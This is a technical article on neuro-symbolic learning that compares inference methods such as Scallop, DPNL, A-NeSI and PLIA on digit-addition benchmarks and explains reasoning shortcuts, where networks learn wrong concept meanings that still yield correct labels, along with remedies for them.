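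Other engines use GPUs in different ways. According to *DPNL*, KLay rearranges circuits so that many parts run in parallel, Lobster runs whole logic programs on the GPU, and Dolphin leaves the logic on the CPU and moves only the probability calculations to the GPU. All three reduce the time per operation, but if the number of operations still grows exponentially with problem size, the speedup makes only slightly larger problems feasible.

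### Keeping the likeliest explanations

Scallop, which Jiani Huang, Ziyang Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps only the k most probable explanations of a label. It then computes the exact probability that at least one of them holds. This limits the size of the formula and the amount of computation.

The shortcut loses more when the network is poorly trained. If the label is 135 and an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the 64 explanations are equally likely, and Scallop with k = 3 keeps less than 5% of their total probability. The choice of those three is arbitrary, but training pushes the network toward them. Once the network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, the true explanation alone has a probability of 0.96, so dropping the others hardly matters.

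In *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained several systems for one pass over the data. Scallop averaged 82.6% on two-digit sums, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. It did not finish four-digit sums within six hours. With more training and a tuned k, other researchers got 95.4% and 90.9% on the same two tasks. They found that k = 3 worked best for addition and k = 6 for small Sudoku grids, and that no value of k made 9 by 9 grids feasible.

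A list of explanations can also be shortened before training uses it. In *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026) assume that images with very similar internal codes probably show the same digit. Suppose one pair of images adds up to 8, which allows nine readings, and another adds up to 2, so its first image must be a 0, 1 or 2. If the first images of both pairs have very similar codes, the same limit applies to the first pair, and its nine readings become three.

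Similar images can show different digits. If that image also resembles one from a pair labelled 16, whose digits must each be 7, 8 or 9, no possible reading is left. To avoid this, their method, CLIPPER, solves an optimization problem that discards as many readings as possible while keeping at least one for every example. Across 16 benchmarks, it raised Scallop's accuracy by up to 48%, Dolphin's by up to 53%, and that of a third system, ISED, by up to 8%. CLIPPER usually kept the true reading even when the codes came from an untrained network.

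### Searching with guaranteed bounds

DPNL, the search method that tests partial readings against the label, can compute exact probabilities without writing out the explanations first. For each partial reading, a subroutine called the oracle checks whether all possible completions give the label or none do. DPNL explores further only if the oracle can't establish either. For example, if the label is the sum 135, the last digits of the two numbers must add up to 5 or 15. Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs do, so the search drops the other 90 and all their completions.

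The oracle can be as simple as the addition program run on the digits known so far. It can also be a logic solver or code written for the task. A weak oracle slows the search but never makes the answer wrong.

The search can also stop early and still give a guaranteed range. In the DeepProbLog example, the first image has a probability of 0.8 of being a "3" and 0.2 of being a "5", the second has 0.3 and 0.7, and the label is 8. Before the search, the label's probability lies between 0 and 1. Checking 3 + 5, which matches the label, raises the lower bound to 0.56. Checking 3 + 3, which doesn't match, rules out 0.24 and lowers the upper bound to 0.76. A user who accepts an error of 0.1 can stop here and take the midpoint, 0.66, instead of computing the exact value, 0.62.

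Scallop offers no such control, because k fixes the number of explanations it keeps but does not indicate how much probability it discards.

In the 2025 experiments by Valentin and colleagues, exact DPNL was the only exact system that finished three- and four-digit sums, with accuracies of 87.9% and 82.6%. DeepProbLog matched it on one and two digits but ran out of time on longer sums. In the newer tests in *DPNL*, reasoning about one training example took 0.03 seconds for two digits, 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four. If that trend continued, one eight-digit example would take about two days, and the exact version did time out on eight digits.

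A time limit per example cut the time for four-digit sums from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds and left accuracy at about 83%. It also made eight-digit sums possible, at 1.9 seconds per example and 72.3% accuracy, though the standard deviation was 26 points. Accuracy drops if the limit is too tight. When the task was to say whether a 4 by 4 grid of handwritten digits obeyed the Sudoku rules, accuracy was 88% with 0.08 seconds per grid but 53%, barely above guessing, with 0.06.

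Small problems may need none of this. *DPNL* includes a task in which a fixed decision tree names a plant species from three features of a leaf, which have at most 120 combinations. Exact DPNL got 80.8% right after about 10 minutes of training. REINFORCE, which only samples and checks, got 79.6% in under 7 minutes, a difference well within the noise.

### A neural stand-in for the reasoner

A-NeSI trains a second network to imitate the reasoner by predicting the label from the concept probabilities. Once this network predicts well, backpropagation can carry the label error through it to the concept extractor without any model counting.

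A-NeSI trains the stand-in without images. It generates a set of digit probabilities, draws digits from them and adds the digits with an ordinary program. The stand-in learns to predict the result from the probabilities. Generated data matters because real data covers so little, with only 2,000 training examples for about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums of 15-digit numbers. When van Krieken and colleagues trained the stand-in only on the probabilities that the extractor produced, accuracy on 15-digit sums fell to almost zero. An untrained extractor gives nearly the same probabilities for every image, so the stand-in learned to ignore them.

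The stand-in also predicts the sum one digit at a time, which takes 152 outputs. A network with one output for every possible 15-digit sum would need 2 × 10¹⁵.

The stand-in predicted only 54.7% of 15-digit sums correctly, but it was good enough to train the extractor. Adding the extractor's top guesses with an ordinary adder gave the correct sum 75.9% of the time.

A-NeSI fell short on a harder task, where the label is the lowest-cost route across a map from the game Warcraft and the extractor has to learn the cost of crossing each tile. It found a lowest-cost route on 94.6% of 12 by 12 maps but only 17.1% of 30 by 30 maps. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the stand-in. Adding REINFORCE's noisy but unbiased gradients raised the average on the larger maps to 67.6%. Six of the ten runs scored above 93%, and the other four got stuck at around 25%.

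### Adding column by column

People add long numbers by working from right to left and carrying, rather than by listing all the pairs that could produce a sum. The same method works with probabilities, so exact calculation takes little computation.

In the earlier example with the label 135, an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The right-hand digits add up to 5 with probability 0.06 and to 15 with probability 0.04. The next column needs only these two probabilities, because the digits to its right affect it only through the carry. The left-hand digits must add up to 13 if there is no carry (probability 0.06) and to 12 if there is one (0.07). The probability of the label is therefore 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.04 × 0.07 = 0.0064. This is the same result as counting 64 explanations out of 10,000 readings, but the calculation doesn't have to list them.

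Each extra digit adds a column, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. But DPNL's search follows each of the ten surviving pairs in the right-hand column separately, although they lead to only two different situations. Its work therefore grows about tenfold or more with each digit.

De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *A Fast Convoluted Story*, built this kind of arithmetic into a system called PLIA. It stores the distribution of a whole number as a list of probabilities and computes sums, multiples, remainders and comparisons directly on such lists. Adding two independent numbers means combining their lists by convolution, the operation that multiplies polynomials. If one number is 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and another is 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, we can write

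(0.3 + 0.7x)(0.6 + 0.4x) = 0.18 + 0.54x + 0.28x²,

and read off the probabilities of the sums 0, 1 and 2.

Multiplying out the brackets takes one multiplication for every pair of values. The fast Fourier transform avoids this by evaluating both polynomials at enough points, multiplying the values at each point, and recovering the product polynomial from the results. For example, the two brackets equal 0.3 and 0.6 at x = 0, 1 and 1 at x = 1, and −0.4 and 0.2 at x = −1. Their products are 0.18, 1 and −0.08, and the polynomial above is the only one of its degree that fits them. The transform uses complex numbers as its points, which lets it reuse most of the arithmetic from one point to another, so the number of steps for lists of length N grows roughly as N log N instead of N². PLIA also rescales the probabilities because very small ones would otherwise be lost to rounding.

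The transform saves little time on single digits but a lot on large numbers. Dice, a language that compiles such sums into circuits, took roughly 1,000 seconds to add two uncertain numbers with about 33,000 possible values each, while PLIA took about 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires compared PLIA with three other systems on addition, with a 24-hour limit. The table gives median accuracy and training time.

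| System | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits | 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 94.2%, 88 min | over 24 h | over 24 h | over 24 h |
| Scallop | 95.4%, 23 min | 90.9%, 50 min | over 24 h | over 24 h |
| A-NeSI | 95.4%, 41 min | 92.4%, 54 min | 74.7%, 715 min | over 24 h |
| PLIA (exact) | 95.9%, 2 min | 91.6%, 2 min | 79.1%, 8 min | 43.0%, 12 min |

The 43% on 50-digit numbers corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.2% on each digit.

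De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires gave every system the same carry rule, so the rule alone does not explain PLIA's lead. DeepProbLog cannot take full advantage of the rule. As Valentin and colleagues explain, it first writes out the explanations of a label as one long formula, which can grow exponentially before the compiler can merge anything.

DeepStochLog, which Thomas Winters and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a similar limit. Its programs are grammars, in which rules expand a symbol into a sequence such as a row of digits. Each rule has a probability, which a network can supply, and the probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Each step uses one rule, so different derivations exclude one another and their probabilities can be added without a circuit to prevent double counting. The system also stores and reuses partial results. In van Krieken and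 colleagues' comparison, it was the most accurate on sums of one, two and four digits, at 97.9%, 96.4% and 92.7%. But it had to write out all the instances of its rules beforehand, and at more than four digits they no longer fitted in memory.

PLIA trades generality for speed. It handles only sums of independent whole numbers, multiplied by constants, and simple comparisons and branches on the results. For visual Sudoku, De Smet and Zuidberg Dos Martires had to rewrite the rules as sums, for instance that the number of 7s in a row is one. Each cell appears in several sums, so the sums depend on one another, but PLIA multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, which makes its Sudoku results approximate. On 9 by 9 grids, where guessing gets 50%, PLIA was right 63.0% of the time after about 6 minutes of training, while A-NeSI got 61.5% after more than two hours. With a network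 that could already read digits, time-limited DPNL reached 75.7% on the same task and A-NeSI 72.3%.

### Where cheap approximations get stuck

Addition is a very regular problem, so an approximation that works there may fail on rules with less structure. Maene and colleagues therefore tested the methods on formulas from an annual competition for model-counting programs, keeping only those that exact solvers can handle, and on a set of traffic rules for self-driving cars. For each formula, they set the weights to random values around 0.5, as in an untrained network, and measured how closely each method's gradient matched the direction of the exact one. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The middle column gives the range of averages over three years of the competition.

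| Method | Competition formulas | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.72–0.82 | 0.96 |
| Fuzzy logic, product operators | 0.54–0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gumbel-Softmax (smoothed sampling) | 0.50–0.58 | 0.90 |
| Fuzzy logic, Gödel operators | 0.09–0.11 | 0.19 |
| The 100 best explanations | timed out on some | 0.69 |
| REINFORCE, 10,000 samples | 0.00–0.04 | 0.01 |

Fuzzy logic with product operators does rather well here for a method that evaluates each formula only once. But a gradient that points roughly the right way at the start may not lead to a good solution, so Maene and colleagues also ran a full optimization. They took 33 of the easier competition formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, and used the fast approximations to adjust the weights for up to 10,000 steps to make each formula as probable as possible. None of the methods could do this consistently, although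 an exact solver handles all 33 formulas easily. Adding labels for some of the concepts did not fix the problem either.

WeightME was not part of this second test, because a method that finds satisfying assignments directly has in effect already solved it. Its drawback is that it is slow. None of the samplers or optimizers that Maene and colleagues tried fully matched d4, the exact compiler they used to compute the true gradients.

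Maene and colleagues caution that the formulas they chose may not represent all neuro-symbolic tasks. The fast methods came closest to the exact gradient on the traffic rules, the only set of formulas taken from such a task.

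## Do the learned concepts mean what the rules say they mean?

Even with an exact gradient, training on labels pushes a network only toward the right labels. The rules refer to concepts by names such as `pedestrian`, but nothing in the loss ties a name to its ordinary meaning. If a different meaning produces the same labels, the network may learn that meaning instead.

### Right sums from wrong digits

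Suppose the training data for MNIST addition consists of two pairs of images, a 4 and a 5 labeled with their sum, 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The network reads each image separately. It can learn to read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1. The rule then gives the correct sums, 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5, even though all four digits are wrong. Marconato and colleagues use this example in their 2026 survey. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

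Two more examples would remove the ambiguity. A pair of 5s labeled 10 would force the network to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. A 5 paired with a 3 and labeled 8 would then force it to read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training set, meaning the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on the labels, but differs from the true concept distribution. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a smudged 3 and getting the sum wrong, because they leave the loss higher than it could be and further training can reduce it.

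Shortcuts also occur with plenty of images. MNIST-EvenOdd, a variant of MNIST addition, uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits for training. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. The odd pairs are 1 and 5, 1 and 9, 3 and 7, and 3 and 9. Each pair occurs in both orders. A network can get every sum right with this exchange:

| True digit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
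|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

For example, a network can read a 4 and an 8 as a 9 and a 3, which also add up to 12. A network that sees both images at once can get the right sum in even more ways. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that it could read every pair that sums to 10 as an 8 and a 2 without learning to read digits.

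A different kind of shortcut can arise when labels are few and the rules provide most of the supervision. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes networks that satisfy a rule "if P then Q" by always denying P. A network trained on "every pedestrian is a person" could satisfy the rule by never reporting a pedestrian, and would then learn nothing about people.

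### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving example used throughout comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images. It has 16,082 training, 2,270 validation and 4,572 test images (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*). The system has to predict which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. The rules connect these actions to 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a green light, a stop sign or an obstacle.

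In the simplified version, a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights still gets every action right. The table shows what happens when an ambulance reuses such a network with an added rule that lets it drive on in an emergency unless there is a pedestrian.

| On the road | Network reports | Action under the normal rule | Action in an emergency | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
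| nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| red light | pedestrian | stop | **stop** | go |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The normal rule gives the correct action in all four situations, so even a training set that covers all of them cannot reveal the swap. In an emergency, the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives toward a pedestrian.

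### Counting the readings that fit

Marconato and colleagues found a way in 2023 to count the shortcuts in a task. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts behind an input, and let α be a map that turns each true combination into the one that the network reports. Let β be the function that applies the rules to get a label. A map fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training.

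The correct map, which leaves every combination unchanged, always fits. Any other map that fits is a shortcut.

Suppose two bits, *a* and *b*, are labeled with their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The pairs 00 and 11 both have the label 0, so a fitting map can send each of them to either 00 or 11, and it can send 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. Of the 256 possible maps, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 fit the labels, and 15 of those 16 are shortcuts.

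The number is much smaller if the same network reads each bit separately. That network can only read both values correctly, swap them, or always report the same value. Always reporting the same value fails because it gives an XOR of 0 for every pair. The correct reading and the swap both give the right XOR.

If the label is the sum of the two bits, only the pairs 01 and 10 share a label, so four maps fit the labels. With a shared reader, only the correct map fits, for the same reason as with full MNIST addition. The table compares these rules with two others.

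| Label | Pairs that share each label | Fitting maps, any reader | Fitting maps, shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| a XOR b | 2, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| a or b | 1, 3 | 27 | 1 |

When the training data contains every combination and the reader is unrestricted, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M to the power M. The last row is the `stop` rule. A shared reader would solve the problem there too, but a dashcam image doesn't divide into one half for pedestrians and one for traffic lights. The network uses the whole scene to predict each concept, so it can learn any of the 27 maps.

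The formula also shows what causes shortcuts. The rules determine β, and the training data determines which combinations *g* the map must get right. The network's architecture limits which maps it can learn. The loss depends only on the labels, so in the first example it would not penalize a network that reads both the 2 and the 5 as a 4, as long as it reads the 3 as a 1 and the 4 as a 5. Each remedy in the next section changes one of these four things.

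Bortolotti and colleagues automated the count with countrss, a tool in their benchmark suite, rsbench. It builds a logical formula whose solutions are the fitting maps, then counts them with a model counter. To keep the formula manageable, they assume that each learned concept depends on a single true concept. For the XOR of three bits with all combinations in the training data, the tool finds 24 fitting maps, including the correct one. The network can assign the bits in six orders, and in each it can flip none of them or any two. If "and" replaces XOR, only the six orders remain. With a single training example, the count rises to 192 for XOR. For "and", it rises to 48 if the example's label is true and 336 if it is false.

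These counts cover only networks that assign all probability to one reading of each input. With probabilistic logic, any mixture of two fitting maps also has the lowest possible loss, so a single shortcut implies infinitely many. But most systems cannot represent all these mixtures, because they predict each concept independently. Suppose two bits have an XOR of 1 and there is no evidence for 01 over 10, so the network should give each reading a probability of 0.5. Independent outputs of 0.5 for each bit would give all four readings a probability of 0.25, so the correct label would have a probability of 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69. Predicting 01 with certainty gives a loss of zero, so training favors certainty even without evidence for it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the same effect for any set of readings that the data cannot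 distinguish.

### What the theory guarantees

More data does not remove a shortcut if the new examples contain the same combinations of concepts. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues prove this for unlimited, noise-free data and correct rules. If two concept combinations lead to the same label, we can change a perfect network to output the second combination on every image that shows the first. Every predicted label stays correct, so the changed network has the same loss as the perfect one on any number of images. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from images to concepts.

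Changing the reasoning method doesn't help much either. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning give the same results when the concept extractor is certain, so they share the shortcuts in which it is certain. For probabilistic logic, however, if the correct map is the only one that fits, then any network with the lowest possible loss has learned the correct concepts. This assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

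Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues (a different group from the developers of NeurASP) proposed a measure of how much the rules reveal about the concepts. Their knowledge complexity, from 2024, is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

KC = average over labels y of (number of combinations c that are inconsistent with y).

Three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) give eight combinations. Only one permits the car to go, so the label "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the two labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is 4, out of a maximum of 7. For the four two-bit rules in the table above, the knowledge complexity is 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 if all pairs are equally common, and the number of fitting maps rises as the complexity falls.

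Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, some concept extractor gets every label right while its concept loss is unbounded. This is a worst-case result for unrestricted networks, and it also covers tasks that are harmless in practice. For example, full MNIST addition has a knowledge complexity of 93.3, below the maximum of 99, but it has no shortcuts when the same network reads both digits.

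*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) shows when labels are enough to learn the intended concepts if all images share one reader. If each example contains M images, the rules must give M copies of one concept a different label than M copies of any other. Addition meets this condition, because two 3s add up to 6 and no other pair of equal digits does. XOR does not, because 00 and 11 have the same label.

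To see why this condition works, suppose the network misreads a share *e* of all images as the same wrong digit, for instance 3s as 8s. With pairs of images, about e² of the examples contain two such errors. The true sum is 6 and the predicted sum is 16, so the label is wrong. A low label error therefore implies a low concept error. In general,

concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/M).

The bound gets weaker as M grows. Ignoring the constant, a label error of 1% allows a concept error of 10% with two images per example and 32% with four. Under the bound, halving the concept error takes about four times as many examples with two images and 16 times as many with four. If the rules fail the test, the network can get every label right and every concept wrong, as with the swap for XOR.

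The argument relies on examples that contain the same concept M times. MNIST-EvenOdd has no pairs of equal digits, so a model can still swap even and odd digits there, even though addition passes the test and the digits share a reader.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the meanings of the network's outputs as a constraint puzzle. The unknowns are the concepts the outputs stand for, and the training examples supply the constraints. The task has no shortcuts if the puzzle has exactly one solution. Suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once, and the training data shows only that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two do too. This puzzle has eight solutions.

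A simple test is to swap two concepts in a solution and check whether the constraints still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but a task can have a shortcut even if every swap breaks a constraint. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two concepts breaks a constraint, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 breaks none.

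Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative solution proves that a shortcut exists, and it is easy to check. To prove that no shortcut exists, a program must rule out every alternative, which is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, along with weighted model counting.

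A solver still took about half a second or less on each of the eight rsbench tasks that Takemura and colleagues tested, stopping at 10,000 solutions. It found one shortcut for XOR, the swap. For MNIST-EvenOdd it found 35, because six ways to read the even digits and six to read the odd ones give 36 combinations, one of which is correct. If the network must also use every digit exactly once, only the exchange in the table remains. This requirement removed all the shortcuts in two other digit tasks, but the two driving tasks reached the 10,000 limit with or without it. The driving counts are upper bounds, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each task, and the full training data would rule out some of the alternatives.

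### How often networks learn shortcuts

The theory shows that a network can learn a shortcut, but it might still learn the correct concepts. To measure how often networks learn shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks whose training data included every combination of concepts. They kept training new models until 30 per method had an almost perfect fit. On the XOR of three bits, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On MNIST addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, compared with 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

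These networks processed all the bits or both digits together. When the researchers made them process each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut on either task. Some of the shortcuts that joint processing allows are mild, such as reporting the two digits in swapped order, which leaves every sum unchanged. Shortcuts can also appear in only some runs, as in DeepProbLog's poker experiment.

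Separate processing was not enough for MNIST-EvenOdd. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guesses would get about one digit in ten right, so scores this close to zero mean that the networks misread the digits systematically, as when they swap even and odd digits.

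On the real driving images of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's F1 score was 71.4% for actions and 39.4% for concepts. Marconato and colleagues compared it with a version whose concept extractor was trained only on concept labels and then frozen, which scored 64.8% for actions and 60.3% for concepts. Training on the actions therefore improved the decisions but made the concepts less accurate. Shortcuts don't explain all of DeepProbLog's concept errors, since even the extractor trained with full concept labels scored only about 60%. Some of the dataset's annotations are poor, which made the task harder.

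Bortolotti and colleagues compared more types of models on rsbench. Besides DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, they tested a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and combines them with a learned linear layer instead of rules. It was also given labels for some of the concepts. They also tested an ordinary neural network and one built on CLIP, a pretrained model for images and text. Neither predicts concepts explicitly, so the researchers used a separate method to extract them from the networks' internal activations.

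The first of their three tasks is MNIST-EvenOdd, this time with both digits in one image. In the second, Kand-Logic, the model sees several small pictures of colored shapes and decides whether they all follow the same pattern, such as every shape in a picture having a different color. The third, SDD-OIA, is a version of the driving task with computer-generated scenes. Each cell gives the F1 score for labels, then for concepts.

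| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP-based network | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

No model scored above 0.61 for concepts on any task. DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digits on MNIST-EvenOdd, so it merged several digits into one as well as renaming digits. The concept scores of the last two models are less reliable because the extraction method adds noise.

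Bortolotti and colleagues also used the SDD-OIA generator to test the ambulance scenario. They kept the concepts but changed the rules so that the vehicle may cross a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. The concept bottleneck model fell from 0.60 to 0.45 and the ordinary network from 0.93 to 0.47, while the CLIP-based network only fell from 0.90 to 0.81. We would expect wrong concepts to lower the scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks when the rules change. The ordinary and CLIP-based networks have no rules to replace, so their results depend more on how well they handle unfamiliar situations in general. CLIP's broad pretraining may have helped.

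### What a shortcut damages

A shortcut does not reduce label accuracy on data like the training data or stop the system from following its rules. Marconato and colleagues consider a shortcut harmless if the user only needs correct and consistent labels and the task will not change.

The problems start when the concepts are reused for another task. A network that has learned the exchange in MNIST-EvenOdd reads a 0 and a 1 as a 5 and a 6, so it adds them up to 11. The ambulance fails for the same reason. It follows its new rule exactly, but it drives on because it detects no `pedestrian`. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) argues that shortcuts therefore undermine the safety case for neuro-symbolic systems, since label accuracy does not reveal them.

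Errors can also spread when a system learns new tasks. Suppose a car's network already confuses pedestrians with red lights, and developers continue training it with a new rule that the car must stop at stop signs. Marconato and colleagues warn that the network may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too, because the car would still stop correctly.

Wrong explanations can also mislead people. An engineer who reads that the car stopped for a red light, when a person was crossing, might look for a fault in the traffic-light detector, or might trust a car that has never learned what a pedestrian is.

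Formal verification has the same weakness. Engineers can use automated reasoning to prove that a network satisfies a property such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". The proof needs a concept extractor, often from a third party, to define what counts as a pedestrian in an image. If that extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the engineers will have proved that the car always stops at red lights.

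## How can wrong concept meanings be prevented or detected?

Developers can reduce shortcuts by changing any of their four causes: the rules, the training data, the loss or the network's architecture. If some concepts remain ambiguous, developers can train the system to express uncertainty about them, so that users know which ones to distrust.

### More rules and more tasks

A new rule can exclude a wrong meaning that the old rules allowed. The `stop` rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the fact that a red and a green light never appear together. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights will output both red and green, which breaks the new rule. The new rule requires no labels, but the training images must include such a scene. A network that classifies both red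 lights and pedestrians as pedestrians still breaks neither rule. No such rule can be added for arithmetic, because any change to the addition rule would change the task.

Developers can also train one concept extractor on several tasks, so that a wrong meaning remains possible only if it gives the right labels in all of them. For example, 60 readings fit the two training pairs from the last section, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If each example also states whether the first digit is larger, 15 readings still fit, including one that reads the 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1. If each example gives the sum and the product but not the comparison, four readings fit. The survey counts only the correct one, but swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. With the sum, the product and the comparison, only the correct reading fits.

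In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on just three pairs of digits. The table shows concept F1 scores in percent.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

However, every task needs its own labels, and someone has to find a second task that separates the confused concepts. The survey lists how to construct such tasks efficiently as an open problem.

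### Labels for some of the concepts

Training on concept labels addresses wrong meanings directly by adding a term to the loss for each concept the network misclassifies. In the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can classify concepts correctly in the labelled combinations and wrongly in the others.

On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving images, training with concept labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its score for actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. Many images had bad labels that marked the concepts needed to predict a left turn as absent, so every version of DeepProbLog learned to report them as absent. A model that combined concepts with a learned linear layer instead of rules scored higher than DeepProbLog trained with concept labels, with 62.1% for concepts and 70.8% for actions, but such a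 model is not guaranteed to obey the traffic rules.

Prototypes need fewer labels. In a 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia, which the survey describes, people label a few example images of each concept. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each concept to get its prototype. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. For example, if the list is at distance 1 from the prototype for "3" and distance 3 from the one for "8", a softmax over the negative distances gives "3" a probability of 0.88 and "8" a probability of 0.12, ignoring other digits.

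If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. Concepts that look alike or have no clear visual form may not cluster this way. According to the survey, full concept labels and prototypes each removed all shortcuts on benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but neither removed all of them on BDD-OIA.

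### Losses that need no concept labels

A reconstruction loss adds a second network, the decoder, which is trained to redraw the input from the predicted concepts. If the first network reads both 2s and 5s as 4s, the loss is high because the decoder receives the same concept for two different digits. But if the first network swaps two digits, the decoder can learn the swapped labels and redraw every image correctly.

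In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) calculated how much reconstruction helps in the three-bit XOR task. Each of the two labels applies to four of the eight bit combinations. An unrestricted network can read each combination as any of the four that share its label, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways to get every label right. Reconstruction requires the network to give each combination a different reading, which leaves 4! × 4! = 576. Labelling a combination's concepts fixes only that combination's reading. The table applies their formulas, with the labelled combinations split evenly between the two XOR values.

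| Combinations with concept labels | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 of 8 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 6 of 8 | 16 | 1 |

DeepProbLog trained with a decoder on one task reconstructed the input and predicted the labels perfectly, but still learned the wrong bits. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to photographs, because the decoder has to separate objects such as pedestrians from the street, which usually takes extra information such as object outlines. The number of concept labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations.

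Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the network to give the same concepts to two slightly altered copies of an image, for instance a digit shifted by a few pixels, and different concepts to different images. This discourages merging but does not guarantee its absence. The alterations must also preserve the image's meaning, so turning digits upside down would not work, because a 6 would become a 9.

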